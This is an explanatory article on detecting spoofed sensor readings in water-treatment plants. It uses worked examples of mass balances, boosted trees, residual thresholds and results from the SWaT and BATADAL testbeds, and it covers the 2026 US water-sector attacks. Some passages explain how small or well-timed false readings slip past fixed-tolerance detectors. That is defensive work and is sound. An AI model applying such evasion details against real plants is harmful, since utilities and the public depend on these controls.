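# Detecting spoofed sensor readings in water-treatment plants with learned predictive models

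## Sensors in a water-treatment plant and what a spoofed reading is

A water-treatment plant makes water from a river, lake or well fit to drink. Sensors measure the water's flow, its level in the tanks and what it contains, and industrial computers use those measurements to switch pumps and valves, mostly without human intervention. Someone who gets into a plant's control network may be able to replace a measurement with a false one, called a spoofed reading, and the computers will then switch the wrong equipment or fail to switch anything. One defence is a model trained on the plant's own records that predicts what each sensor should read a few seconds or minutes ahead. A large gap between the prediction and the measurement suggests that the measurement is false. The same predictions can also warn operators that a tank is on course to overflow, even when every sensor is working.

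A sensor's reading is the value it sends to the plant's computers, which engineers call programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The reading from a tank's level sensor should match the actual water level, but the PLCs have only the reading. Each PLC runs its program in a continuous loop. On each pass, it takes in the latest readings, works out which pumps should run and which valves should be open, and sends the commands.

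Four kinds of sensor matter most. Flow meters measure how fast water moves through a pipe. Pressure sensors sit on pipes and on either side of filters, where a growing pressure difference usually means that the filter is clogging. Level sensors measure the height of water in a tank, and chemical sensors track properties such as acidity (pH) or leftover chlorine. Many of these readings are related. If flow meters show water entering a tank and none leaving, for example, the level must rise at a rate that can be calculated from the flow and the tank's floor area. Data from the rest of the plant can therefore help estimate what any one sensor should be reading.

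### The SWaT testbed

Much of the research on this problem uses the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small plant in Singapore that purifies real water for security experiments and serves no households. The research centre iTrust, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, runs it. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* gives 18 March 2015 as the date the plant went into service. The plant can treat up to five gallons (about 19 litres) a minute.

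The security company Kaspersky lists the six stages of treatment. Stage one takes in raw water and stores it in a tank. Stage two doses it with disinfecting chemicals. In stage three, ultrafiltration, pumps push the water through a membrane with very fine pores. In stage four, ultraviolet lamps remove leftover chlorine, which would damage the next membrane. In stage five, reverse osmosis, higher pressure forces the water through a much denser membrane that holds back dissolved salts. Stage six washes the ultrafiltration membrane by running water backwards through it.

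Chen, Xuan and colleagues (2020) describe the plant's control system in *Active Fuzzing for Testing and Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*. Each stage has its own controller, which exchanges data with that stage's sensors and equipment over one network and with the other controllers over another. A pump in one stage can therefore depend on the level of a tank further along, and a false reading in one place can have effects elsewhere. They count 42 sensors and actuators, an actuator being anything a controller can switch, such as a pump or a motorised valve. The public recordings of the plant have more channels. Kaspersky's description gives 25 sensors and 26 actuators, 51 in total. The larger figure matters for a learned model, which has to learn from all 51 channels.

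The recordings come from the historian, a database that stores readings and commands as the plant runs. In data that iTrust released from a 2019 exercise, the historian kept one row of measurements per second. iTrust has also published recordings made while researchers attacked the plant, and these have become a standard benchmark for detection methods.

A historian stores the readings it receives and cannot check them against the water. If it takes its data from the controller, any false reading that reaches the controller is archived too. Anyone who trains a model on such an archive must therefore assume, as Chen and colleagues explicitly do, that the historian's data are true, the plant was in good health, and nobody else was attacking it at the time. These conditions are easy to arrange in a laboratory, but a working utility would have to be confident that its months of archived data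 are clean before using them to represent normal operation.

### The safe range

The makers of SWaT's sensors specify the range each sensor's readings should stay within during normal operation. Chen and colleagues call the plant's physical state unsafe when a *true* reading falls outside that range. In an unsafe state, a tank can overflow or run dry, too much pressure can burst a pipe, and the wrong flow can cause problems in later stages.

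A simple example is a tank with an inlet valve, an outlet at floor level and a level sensor. The tank runs dry at 0 m and overflows at 1.1 m, so its safe range lies between those levels. The controller opens the inlet when the reading falls to the low mark, 0.5 m, closes it when the reading rises to the high mark, 0.8 m, and otherwise leaves the valve as it is. In normal operation the level cycles between the two marks, which leaves a 0.3 m margin below the rim in case something goes wrong.

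Suppose the tank has a floor area of 1.9 square metres and gains 19 litres a minute while the inlet is open. The level then rises one centimetre a minute, and a normal fill from the low mark to the high mark takes half an hour.

Now suppose the reading freezes at 0.6 m during a fill. The controller keeps the inlet valve open because 0.6 m is below the high mark. Twenty minutes later the water passes 0.8 m, where the valve should close, but it stays open. Thirty minutes after that, the water reaches the rim. The operator's screen shows a normal level of 0.6 m for the whole fifty minutes. SWaT, like most plants, raises an alarm when a reading crosses its limit, so the frozen reading would not trigger one.

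A reading that is too low by a fixed amount does less harm, up to a point. If it is 0.2 m low, the inlet closes when the water is at 1.0 m. Nothing spills, but the margin shrinks from thirty minutes of filling to ten. If the error is 0.3 m or more, the water is at the rim by the time the reading reaches the high mark, and the tank overflows. Errors in the other direction empty the tank. If the reading is stuck at 0.9 m, the inlet stays shut while the outlet drains the tank.

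Many tanks have a backup against overflow, such as a float switch near the rim that cuts the inlet without going through the controller. Where such a switch exists and works, a false level reading is a nuisance but does not cause a flood. These backups are a good reason not to overstate the danger of any single false reading, but they cover only the quantities that someone thought to protect separately.

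### True, broken and spoofed readings

A spoofed reading is one that someone has deliberately replaced with a false value. Many other readings look similar from the control room but are not spoofed, and the example tank includes one instance of each case.

| Case | Water in the tank | Reading | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reading, normal | 0.65 m | 0.65 m | The tank is filling as usual |
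| True reading, outside the safe range | 1.10 m | 1.10 m | The inlet valve has jammed open and water is coming over the rim |
| Broken sensor | 0.95 m | 0.60 m | Dirt has jammed the sensor's float |
| Spoofed reading | 0.95 m | 0.60 m | Someone has replaced the number on its way to the controller |

The definition of a "true" reading has to allow for some measurement error, because a working level sensor jitters by a few millimetres even when the water is still. Most problems with false alarms come from the choice of how much jitter to tolerate.

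The broken sensor and the spoofed one produce the same two values, 0.95 and 0.60, so a method that compares readings with predictions can detect a false reading but can't tell whether dirt or a person caused it. Either way, the tank is fifteen minutes from overflowing, and the right immediate response is to send someone to look at it and work the valve by hand. The cause matters afterwards, because a broken sensor needs a new float, while spoofing calls for a search of the whole network. The evidence for the cause usually comes from maintenance records and network logs.

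Faulty sensors tend to fail in familiar ways, by freezing, drifting, or dropping to zero, whether or not the resulting readings look plausible. Someone spoofing a reading can choose a value that looks plausible, so a detector's record against broken sensors is a poor guide to how well it will detect spoofing.

The definition also leaves out tampering with the operator's screen. If someone changes only the display, the controller still receives the true level and closes the inlet on time, while operators see a false one. Such tampering is also serious, but checks on the controller's incoming data would not detect it.

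### The 2026 attacks on US water systems

In late July 2026, attackers disrupted the control equipment of water systems across the United States. State officials counted more than 30 affected systems in Minnesota, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), a report for NPR. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector that attackers had targeted during July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) describes this as the first public federal figure, though CISA counted systems rather than utilities. Suspicion fell on Iran, which was at war with the United States. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that "all signs point to Iran as the likely culprit". McLaughlin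 reported that the US government had not officially named anyone by 12 August.

The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice of 30 July, reports that the attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of controllers, so that utilities could no longer monitor or operate the equipment. At least one organisation also found changes in the files that hold its controllers' programs. The effects included lost pressure and flooding, and CISA (2026) added boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Neither notice mentions false readings. The operators lost their readings rather than receiving wrong ones, and a plant can notice missing data without a predictive model. The official descriptions closest to spoofing concern an earlier campaign by Iranian-affiliated attackers. The FBI's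 *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory that several agencies last updated on 22 July, days before the Minnesota attacks, describes manipulated data on operators' displays and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, but does not say that controllers received false values. A press release of 7 April by the EPA (2026) refers to "software-based mechanical sensor tampering", but it gives no details and covers several sectors besides water. Spoofed readings in American water plants therefore remain mostly a threat that researchers prepare for, though the EPA's phrase hints that something similar may have happened.

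### Two tasks

A predictive model could also help when alarms are disabled, as they were in the earlier campaign. The agencies reported that those changes let systems enter unsafe states without notifying operators. This can happen while every sensor is reading correctly, so detecting it is a different task from detecting a false reading.

The first task is to decide whether a current reading is false by comparing it with the value implied by the rest of the plant's data. The second is to warn that a true value is about to leave its safe range by comparing a forecast for the next few minutes with a fixed limit, such as the tank's 1.1 m rim.

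False readings and unsafe water levels can each occur without the other. If the inlet valve jams open when the water is at 0.8 m, every reading is accurate, but the tank will overflow in thirty minutes and operators need a warning. If someone changes a reading from 0.65 m to 0.60 m in the middle of a fill and then stops, the reading was false but the tank was never in danger. A method can be good at detecting one problem and nearly useless at detecting the other, so a single "accuracy" figure that combines them means little. Speed is also measured differently for each. Detection delay is the time from the start of the spoofing to the alarm, while lead time is the time from a warning to the moment the water leaves its safe range.

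Chen and colleagues built both a detector and an early-warning system from the same kind of learned model, which is convenient but makes early warning depend on detection. In the earlier spoofed case, the water is at 0.95 m but the reading is 0.60 m. A forecast that starts from the reading predicts an overflow in fifty minutes, when it is really fifteen minutes away.

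## Predicting the next reading with linear models and boosted trees

A forecast needs a rule that turns the plant's present state into a reading a little later. For a tank, physics supplies the rule. The volume of water in a tank changes by what flows in minus what flows out, a relation engineers call a mass balance. Dividing by the floor area turns the change in volume into a change in level:

next level = present level + time step × (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area

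In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) applied this formula in one-second steps to the tank whose marks and rim height the example tank uses. They could work out both flows from the controller's commands, without flow meters, because an open valve or a running pump passes a constant flow and a closed or idle one passes nothing. They considered the formula accurate enough that they tested no other model of that tank.

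Suppose the example tank's inlet delivers 28.5 litres a minute and a pump on its outlet draws 9.5, giving the net gain of 19 litres a minute used earlier. A litre of water spread over one square metre is a millimetre deep, so over 30 seconds the inlet raises the level in this 1.9-square-metre tank by 7.5 mm and the pump lowers it by 2.5 mm. A level of 0.650 m therefore becomes 0.655 m.

### Linear models

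A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, usually with a constant. The mass balance is a linear model whose inputs are the present level, the inflow and the outflow. The level has a weight of 1, the inflow has a weight equal to the time step divided by the floor area, and the outflow has the negative of that weight. For the example tank over 30 seconds, with flows in litres a minute and levels in millimetres, the flow weights are 0.263 and −0.263.

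These weights follow directly from the floor area, but they can also be estimated from the plant's records alone by least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. For example, if the net flow in three half-minute records was 19, 19 and −9.5 litres a minute, and the level changed by 5.2, 4.7 and −2.4 mm, there is only one weight to find. Least squares multiplies each flow by its level change, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the squared flows. The result is 210.9 ÷ 812.25, or 0.260, which corresponds to a floor area of 1.93 square metres, close to the true 1.9. With more inputs the calculation uses matrices but still gives the exact best weights in one step, whereas training a neural network takes many small adjustments and may not reach the best answer.

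Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, automated this for whole plants. Their system, GeCo, takes each sensor in turn, tries sums and products of up to three inputs, fits every candidate by least squares and keeps the one with the smallest average squared error. For the tank in SWaT's first stage it arrived at this equation:

next level = 1.0 × present level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

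This is the mass balance, which nobody had given to GeCo. If the level is in millimetres, the flows are in cubic metres an hour and the step is one second, the two flow weights imply floor areas of about 1.45 and 1.41 square metres. These should be equal because they describe the same tank, so the small gap is a good sign. According to Wolsing and colleagues, experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board tried for months to derive a model of SWaT by hand and failed. GeCo has an easier task because it only has to predict one small step ahead.

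The choice of inputs matters as much as how the model is fitted. Urbina and colleagues compared linear models that include the control commands with autoregressive models, which predict a sensor from its own recent readings alone. Including the commands made it harder for a false reading to go unnoticed, as did using the correlations between sensors.

### Learned process invariants

A process invariant is a relation that holds whenever a plant is running normally, such as the mass balance. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) extracted invariants from SWaT's attack-free recording because they wanted to check that plants jointly training a detector were using genuine records. For each tank, they regressed the level change over five seconds on all the plant's flow meters, with a sparsity penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The penalty shrinks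 unhelpful weights to zero, so the fit keeps only a few inputs.

They judged each equation by its r², which compares a model's errors with those of a crude forecast that always gives the average:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose the example tank's level changes by 5, 5, −2.5 and −2.5 mm in four half-minutes, and a model predicts 4, 5, −2 and −1.5. The squared errors add up to 2.25. The average change is 1.25 mm, and the squared differences from it add up to 56.25, so r² is 1 − 2.25 ÷ 56.25, or 0.96. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0, with no lower limit.

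The fitted balances still contained some flows from other stages, but when Nijsse and colleagues allowed only the tank's own inflow and outflow, r² fell by at most 0.005. For the tank in stage four, the inflow alone was enough, because its outflow hardly varies. The fitted balances therefore depended almost entirely on the pipes an engineer would have picked from the drawings.

Their second kind of invariant links equipment to flow. A pump should pass roughly its usual flow when running and none when stopped. They ignored the moments when equipment was switching, since the flow takes a little time to settle.

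With a cut-off of 0.60 for r², the method kept five invariants on SWaT, two of them mass balances. During one recorded attack, which drained water through the ultrafiltration stage for ten hours, none of the five failed. Nijsse and colleagues then lowered the cut-off to 0.40 and loosened some others, which gave nine invariants, including a balance for the stage-four tank. That balance failed in 89% of the rows from the ten-hour attack. The number of attacks in which more than 1% of rows broke an invariant rose from 12 to 20 out of 35, while the share of normal rows that broke one rose only from 0.21% to 0.36%. Part of this gain comes from hindsight, because they loosened the settings after seeing that the stricter set missed that attack.

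A mass balance also needs meters on every relevant pipe. On WADI, a water-distribution testbed, the same method found seven links between equipment and flow but no reliable mass balance, because no meter measures the water consumers take.

### Where weighted sums fall short

A tank's level is linear in its flows, but the flows may not be linear in any of the signals available to the controllers. Suppose a pump delivers 20 litres a minute when a valve further along is open and nothing when it is closed. Across the four combinations of pump and valve states, the best linear model predicts 15 litres a minute when the pump is running and the valve is open, 5 when only one of these conditions holds, and −5 when neither does. A linear model cannot match all four flows because it has to add the same amount for the pump whether the valve is open or closed.

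Some physical processes are also nonlinear. When hot water enters a cooler tank, the temperature rises by the difference between the two temperatures times the share of hot water in the mixture. A linear model's fixed weights can't reproduce that share as the tank's level changes. Wolsing and colleagues therefore added a mixing formula to GeCo's list of candidates. On HAI, an industrial testbed that includes a boiler, GeCo then found the right flow, level and temperature sensors for the formula.

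Acidity is harder to predict. In the stage Urbina and colleagues studied, the controller starts an acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops it below 6.95, but the water responds late, so the pH swings well past both limits. Their first model was linear with a delay. It predicted that the pH falls by 0.1 per time step from 35 steps after the pump starts, and rises by 0.1 per step from 20 steps after it stops. This model caught crude attacks, but more complex nonlinear models further limited how far an attacker could shift the pH without being detected. A linear fit can include a mixing formula or a delay only after someone has thought of it, and decision trees avoid much of that work.

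### How boosted trees work

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no splits and predicts a fixed number for each final group, or leaf. A single tree can predict the flow exactly for the pump and valve above. It splits first on whether the pump is running, then on whether the valve is open, and predicts 20 litres a minute when both are true and 0 otherwise. Trees therefore suit plants full of on/off equipment, where the effect of a pump in one stage often depends on a valve or a level in another.

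A single small tree gives only a few different predictions, and a very large one starts to fit noise. Gradient boosting uses many small trees and fits each one to the errors left by those before it. In the example tank, boosting can use trees with one split each to predict the change in level over 30 seconds from the inlet valve and the outlet pump.

| Inlet valve | Outlet pump | True change (mm) | Starting prediction | Error left | After first tree | Error left | After second tree |
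|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Off | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| Open | On | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | −1.25 | 5.0 |
| Shut | Off | 0.0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0.0 |
| Shut | On | −2.5 | 2.5 | −5.0 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −2.5 |

The starting prediction is the average of the four changes, 2.5 mm. Splitting the first tree on the pump would cut the total squared error from 62.5 to 56.25, while splitting on the valve would cut it to 6.25, so the tree splits on the valve. It adds the average error on each side of the split to the predictions, which is +3.75 when the valve is open and −3.75 when it is shut. The second tree is fit to the remaining errors, which depend only on the pump. It adds 1.25 when the pump is off and subtracts 1.25 when it is on, which makes all four predictions exact.

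These four cases follow a mass balance, so a linear model would fit them just as well. Boosted trees have an advantage when each tree has two or more splits, because a tree can then represent combinations such as "pump running and valve open".

Real plant data are noisy, and correcting the whole error at each round would fit the noise too. Most software therefore adds only a fraction of each tree's correction, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree above would move the top prediction from 2.5 to 2.875 instead of 6.25, and later trees would gradually close the gap. *Assets Forecasting with Feature Engineering and Transformation Methods for LightGBM* (2025) describes the usual rule, which is to stop adding trees when accuracy on held-back data has not improved for a set number of rounds. LightGBM, a popular boosting program, trains faster by concentrating on the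 cases with the largest remaining errors and sampling the rest at random. *Data-Driven Heat Pump Management* (2025) uses LightGBM for household hot-water systems because it runs well on devices with little computing power, which also matters for plant equipment.

### Values outside the training data

Each leaf holds a fixed number that comes from past records, so a sum of many trees can land slightly outside the range of the training data but cannot follow a trend beyond it. Suppose someone trains boosted trees to predict the example tank's level itself from normal records, which never go above the high mark of 0.8 m, and the inlet valve then jams open. At 1.05 m, the level falls into the same leaves as 0.8 m, so the trees still predict about 0.8 m while the water approaches the rim. The mass balance correctly gives 1.055 m for the next half-minute.

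Predicting the change in level removes most of the problem. An open valve and a running pump add 5 mm every half-minute whether the level is 0.6 m or 1.05 m, so the model can add a change learned in the normal range to the current reading. The prediction is still wrong if a flow is larger than any in the records.

A linear model extrapolates in a straight line, which helps when the physics is linear and can mislead when it isn't. Chemical sensors move outside their training range even without an attack. Nijsse and colleagues found that some chemical readings in SWaT shifted by as much as 18 times their normal spread between the recordings of normal operation and of attacks, which they attributed to exhausted reagents and dirty probes. They left those sensors out of both the invariants and the detector, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but a working plant that did the same would have no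 check on its chemical readings.

### Accuracy on SWaT

Chen and colleagues compared linear models and boosted trees on SWaT. They first built the models to generate test attacks, and later reused them for detection and early warning. They trained a separate model for each sensor. The inputs came from the plant's control traffic, the messages that controllers exchange with their sensors and equipment. They took 16 kinds of message from the first four stages and joined the contents into one row of 2,752 bits, without working out what any of the bits meant. The value to predict was the sensor's later reading, taken from the historian.

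The prediction horizon was 5 seconds for flow and pressure and 30 seconds for tank levels, which move more slowly. The example tank needs the longer horizon because its level rises by less than a millimetre in 5 seconds of filling, which sensor jitter would hide, but by 5 mm in 30 seconds. The models predicted the reading itself for flow and pressure, and the change in the reading for tanks. Chen and colleagues explain that flow and pressure settle quickly at a new value after a disturbance. A tank's level keeps rising or falling, and predicting its change also avoids the trees' extrapolation problem.

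They collected 230 minutes of data, kept the last 50 for testing and trained on between 10 and 180 minutes of the rest. They repeated every step ten times and reported the median r². These are some of the results:

| Sensor | Linear, 30 min | Trees, 30 min | Linear, 180 min | Trees, 180 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, stage 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Flow, stage 2 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
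| Flow, stage 3 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Flow, stage 4 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Pressure difference, stage 3 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Tank level, stage 1 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Tank level, stage 3 | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Tank level, stage 4 | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.66 | 0.84 |

With three hours of training data, the boosted trees predicted better than the linear models on seven of the eight sensors. If the example tank's half-minute changes were +5 and −2.5 mm equally often, an r² of 0.90 would correspond to a typical error of about 1.2 mm, and an r² of 0.73 to about 2 mm.

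The trees needed more data. With ten minutes of data, all eight tree models scored below zero. For the stage-one tank, the trees still scored below zero with 30 minutes, then reached 0.39 with 40 minutes and 0.79 with an hour. This is probably because short recordings contain too few changes. The example tank takes half an hour to fill, so a ten-minute recording could easily miss every movement of the inlet valve, and a tree cannot learn from an input that never varies.

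More training data did not always help. The trees for the stage-three tank scored 0.82 with 60 minutes of training data, 0.55 with 100 and 0.73 with 180. Fifty minutes of test data may cover only one or two cycles of a slow tank, so small differences between the tank scores mean little. The large gap between the models on the stage-four tank is more meaningful, because the linear model's score there stayed below about 0.3 at every length of training.

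Chen and colleagues attribute that failure to the tank's many interactions with other stages, which they consider too complicated for a linear model. The invariants suggest a narrower explanation, since Nijsse and colleagues kept a linear equation with only the measured inflow as a balance for the same tank, at least under their looser cut-off. The two studies used different recordings and horizons, but the main difference is probably in the inputs. A model given the measured flow can predict the level with a simple sum, while a model given only the raw contents of control messages must also work out the flow, which depends on combinations of pumps and valves. Boosted trees may therefore do little to improve tank-level predictions in a plant with good flow meters.

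### Comparison with neural networks

Much of the research on detecting false readings uses neural networks rather than these simpler models. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (Yugay, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear model with six neural networks on SWaT. The linear model predicts each channel as a weighted sum of the recent readings of all channels, with weights fitted by least squares, and a large squared error is a sign of an anomaly. The comparison used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector finds most of the attacks and raises few false alarms.

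The linear model had an F1 score of 0.97 and the best neural network 0.93, but this version of F1 is generous because a single alarm during an attack earns credit for the whole attack. When the alarm had to come within the first five time steps, the scores were 0.82 and 0.77. When each attack also counted as a single event, regardless of its length, they fell to 0.16 and 0.05. The linear model scored higher on all three measures, but neither model did well on the strictest one.

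Yugay and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the linear model's strength. If a signal is a stationary Gaussian process, meaning roughly that its random variation is bell-shaped and follows the same pattern at all times, then the best prediction from a fixed window of past readings is a weighted sum of those readings. Solving for the weights exactly also matters, since similar linear models trained iteratively ranked well below the least-squares version on collections of single-sensor data. Neural networks did better on anomalies where each point looked normal by itself but the shape of the whole stretch did not. They also beat the linear model on one set of spacecraft data.

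Other comparisons on SWaT are closer. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests principal component analysis, a linear method that learns which sensors normally vary together and makes no forecast. On SWaT it had a 92% chance of ranking a moment of attack above a normal one, the same as a convolutional neural network. On a second measure, which penalises false alarms more heavily, the network scored 82 and principal component analysis scored 77. Wolsing and colleagues found a clearer gap in favour of fitted equations, with GeCo detecting 86% of SWaT's attacks with 4 false alarms, while a neural network that also forecasts the next reading detected 75% with 36.

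All these figures measure detection, so they are only indirect evidence about prediction. Better prediction does not necessarily improve detection. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, cut a neural network's prediction error on normal data by 27.3%, but that did not by itself separate attacks more clearly from normal operation. The comparisons also leave open how well boosted trees would do, because neither Yugay and colleagues nor Wolsing and colleagues included them. The best direct evidence for trees on SWaT's sensors still comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared them only with linear models.

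### Relations written by a language model

GeCo can only choose from the formulas on its list. *PIA* (physics-informed agents; Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) replaces the list with a language model that proposes formulas. The model receives a plain-language description of the plant and tools for testing ideas on records of normal operation. It might propose, for example, that a pump's flow depends on whether the pump is running and on the pressure rise across it. Least squares then fits the formula's coefficients to one part of the records. The tools measure how well the relation holds on another part, how often it would raise a false alarm and whether it would detect an artificial shift in one of the sensors. The language model revises its proposals and then submits between 4 and 24 relations.

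The language model is used only during design. The plant then runs a fixed list of about twenty formulas, which an engineer can read and correct one at a time. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model, a design session took a little over three minutes on average, and the finished formulas processed three months of hourly data in 33 milliseconds.

The test used BATADAL, a simulated city water network with seven tanks and eleven pumps. On the final set of seven attacks, the version designed with Opus reached an F1 of 0.878, compared with 0.504 for the best of six statistical and neural detectors. The difference came mostly from attacks that hid their effects by replaying or shifting sensor readings. The six other detectors flagged most of these attacks at the start but then stopped, while the readings kept violating the fitted relations for almost the whole attack.

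Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the language model had no tools and wrote relations from the description alone, F1 fell by 0.28. When it had no description and had to work out which anonymous signals were pumps and tanks, F1 was still 0.858. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did better with anonymous signals (0.842) than with the full description (0.731). Testing against data evidently helped more than the plant description, although the description did help Opus name the component under attack.

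The six rival detectors did not include the closest comparison, a system that searches for physical equations automatically. GeCo, which uses no language model, had already scored an F1 of 0.823 across 14 BATADAL attacks. The two studies did not use identical tests, but their scores are close enough to suggest that most of the improvement over neural networks comes from using physical relations, however they are found. The language model may contribute more for processes that fit no ready-made template, such as chemical dosing, but BATADAL has no chemical sensors to test this.

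The relations between readings almost completely failed to detect one of the seven attacks, which altered a tank's level reading on its way to a controller. The detectors received only the recorded level, which stayed within its normal band, so the false reading could not break a relation. The version designed with Opus raised an alarm for only 19% of the attack, around a single brief disturbance, and the other detectors performed about the same.

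## Comparing each reading with its prediction

When a prediction comes due, a detector compares it with the reading that arrives at that moment. The difference is the residual:

residual = reading − prediction

A positive residual means the reading is higher than the model predicted. The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever the size of a single residual reaches a threshold. Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used this rule. The next section covers rules that add up residuals over time.

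In one cycle on the example tank, the level reads 0.650 m at 10:00:00, with the inlet valve open and the outlet pump running. The model predicts a rise of 5 mm, to 0.655 m at 10:00:30, and the detector stores that prediction. At 10:00:30 the sensor reads 0.657 m. The residual is +2 mm, which is within the 5 mm tolerance, so the detector raises no alarm. A reading of 0.600 m would have given a residual of −55 mm and triggered an alarm.

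If the detector predicts thirty seconds ahead and makes a new prediction every second, it always holds thirty predictions for readings that have not yet arrived. When the first false reading arrives, the detector can immediately compare it with the prediction made thirty seconds earlier, so the horizon does not delay detection.

### A fixed tolerance

Chen and colleagues built their SWaT detector this way. For flow and pressure, it raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 5% of the largest value the sensor can report. For tank levels the limit is 5, with no unit given, but the unit is almost certainly millimetres. The test used SWaT's historian recordings, which give tank levels in millimetres (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017, *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*). Also, if the levels were percentages of a full tank, the limit would repeat the 5% rule and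 there would be no need for a separate one.

The tolerance for tanks is therefore much tighter than for the other sensors. Five per cent of the example tank's 1.1 m would be 55 mm, more than five minutes of filling. A model can stay within a few millimetres because it only has to predict a small change over 30 seconds.

Unlike a fixed tolerance, the limits that Nijsse and colleagues set from data depend on how accurate each model is. They measured the residuals on a stretch of normal operation not used for fitting, found the size that 99.9% of them stayed below, and multiplied it by 1.5. If 99.9% of the example tank's normal residuals were below 2 mm, its limit would be 3 mm. More accurate models get tighter limits, and the looser limits on poor models prevent frequent false alarms.

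### The test on shifted readings

To test their detector, Chen and colleagues took 1,000 readings per sensor from the recordings and moved each one up or down by a random amount. The shifts were between 5% and 10% of the sensor's maximum, or between 5 and 10 mm for tanks. The models then predicted each reading from the data 5 or 30 seconds earlier. These are the percentages of shifted readings that the detector caught after 90 minutes of training:

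| Sensor | Linear model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, stage 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Flow, stage 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Flow, stage 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Flow, stage 4 | 62.9* | 100 |
| Pressure difference, stage 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Tank level, stage 1 | 67.8* | 95.3 |
| Tank level, stage 3 | 39.3* | 92.3 |
| Tank level, stage 4 | 13.2* | 74.1 |

An asterisk marks a false-positive rate above 5%, which Chen and colleagues considered too high for practical use. The linear models matched the trees on four of the five flow and pressure sensors, but failed on the fifth and on every tank. With 40 minutes of training, the trees caught every shift in flow and pressure, but they caught 72 to 76% of the shifts on the tanks and raised too many false alarms. The extra 50 minutes of training raised detection above 90% on the first two tanks. On the stage-four tank, it reduced false alarms but did not improve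 detection.

The figures with asterisks mean little even as detection rates, because a model with large errors raises alarms on true and false readings alike. If a prediction is 20 mm off, shifting the reading by 10 mm in either direction still leaves a residual of at least 10 mm, so the detector flags every false reading along with the true ones.

The misses on the other tanks come from smaller errors. The smallest shift in the test equals the tolerance, so practically every miss requires a prediction error that partly cancels the shift. Suppose the example tank's inlet closes 22 seconds after the model makes a prediction. The model allowed for 30 seconds of inflow, so its prediction is 2 mm too high. If someone raises the reading by 6 mm, the residual is only 4 mm and no alarm sounds. With this error, the detector misses every upward shift below 7 mm. If shifts are spread evenly from 5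 to 10 mm, it catches 60% of the upward ones. It catches every downward shift because the error adds to the residual, so it catches 80% overall if half the shifts go each way.

A prediction error of *e* millimetres hides a fraction *e*/10 of such shifts, as long as the error is below 5 mm. Working backwards from the trees' results gives average errors of about 0.5 mm for the stage-one tank, 0.8 mm for stage three and 2.6 mm for stage four. These are rough estimates, because Chen and colleagues describe the shifts only as random.

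A high r² did not guarantee good detection. Chen and colleagues give no r² scores for 90 minutes of training. With 80 minutes, the trees scored 0.79 on both the stage-three and stage-four tanks. With 100 minutes, they scored 0.55 on stage three and 0.88 on stage four. Yet the trees detected far more shifts on the stage-three tank, probably partly because r² compares a model's errors with how much the level normally moves, while the tolerance is a fixed number of millimetres. The r² scores also come from a different recording.

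Chen and colleagues concede that random shifts may not represent a real attacker's behaviour. Their test was demanding in one respect, because the shifts were small. A 10 mm error would move the inlet's closing point from 0.80 m to 0.81 m, far below the rim. A constant error large enough to overflow the tank would be at least thirty times that size, and its sudden arrival would be easy to detect. But the test included no readings that changed gradually and none chosen with the tolerance in mind, which a later section discusses. In early tests, Urbina and colleagues' detector caught every attack they tried on SWaT's acid dosing, but they similarly warn that it is very easy to create attacks that a detector will catch.

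The readings around each shifted one were also genuine. Real spoofing may last for minutes or hours, and after the first half-minute the model may be predicting from false data.

### When the model starts from the false reading

The mass balance adds the net inflow to the present level, which comes from the sensor whose readings may be false. Suppose someone lowers the example tank's reading by a constant 0.2 m from 10:00:30 to 10:02:00.

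| Time | Water (m) | Reading (m) | Prediction (m) | Residual (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0 |
| 10:00:30 | 0.655 | 0.455 | 0.655 | −200 |
| 10:01:00 | 0.660 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0 |
| 10:01:30 | 0.665 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0 |
| 10:02:00 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.470 | +200 |
| 10:02:30 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0 |

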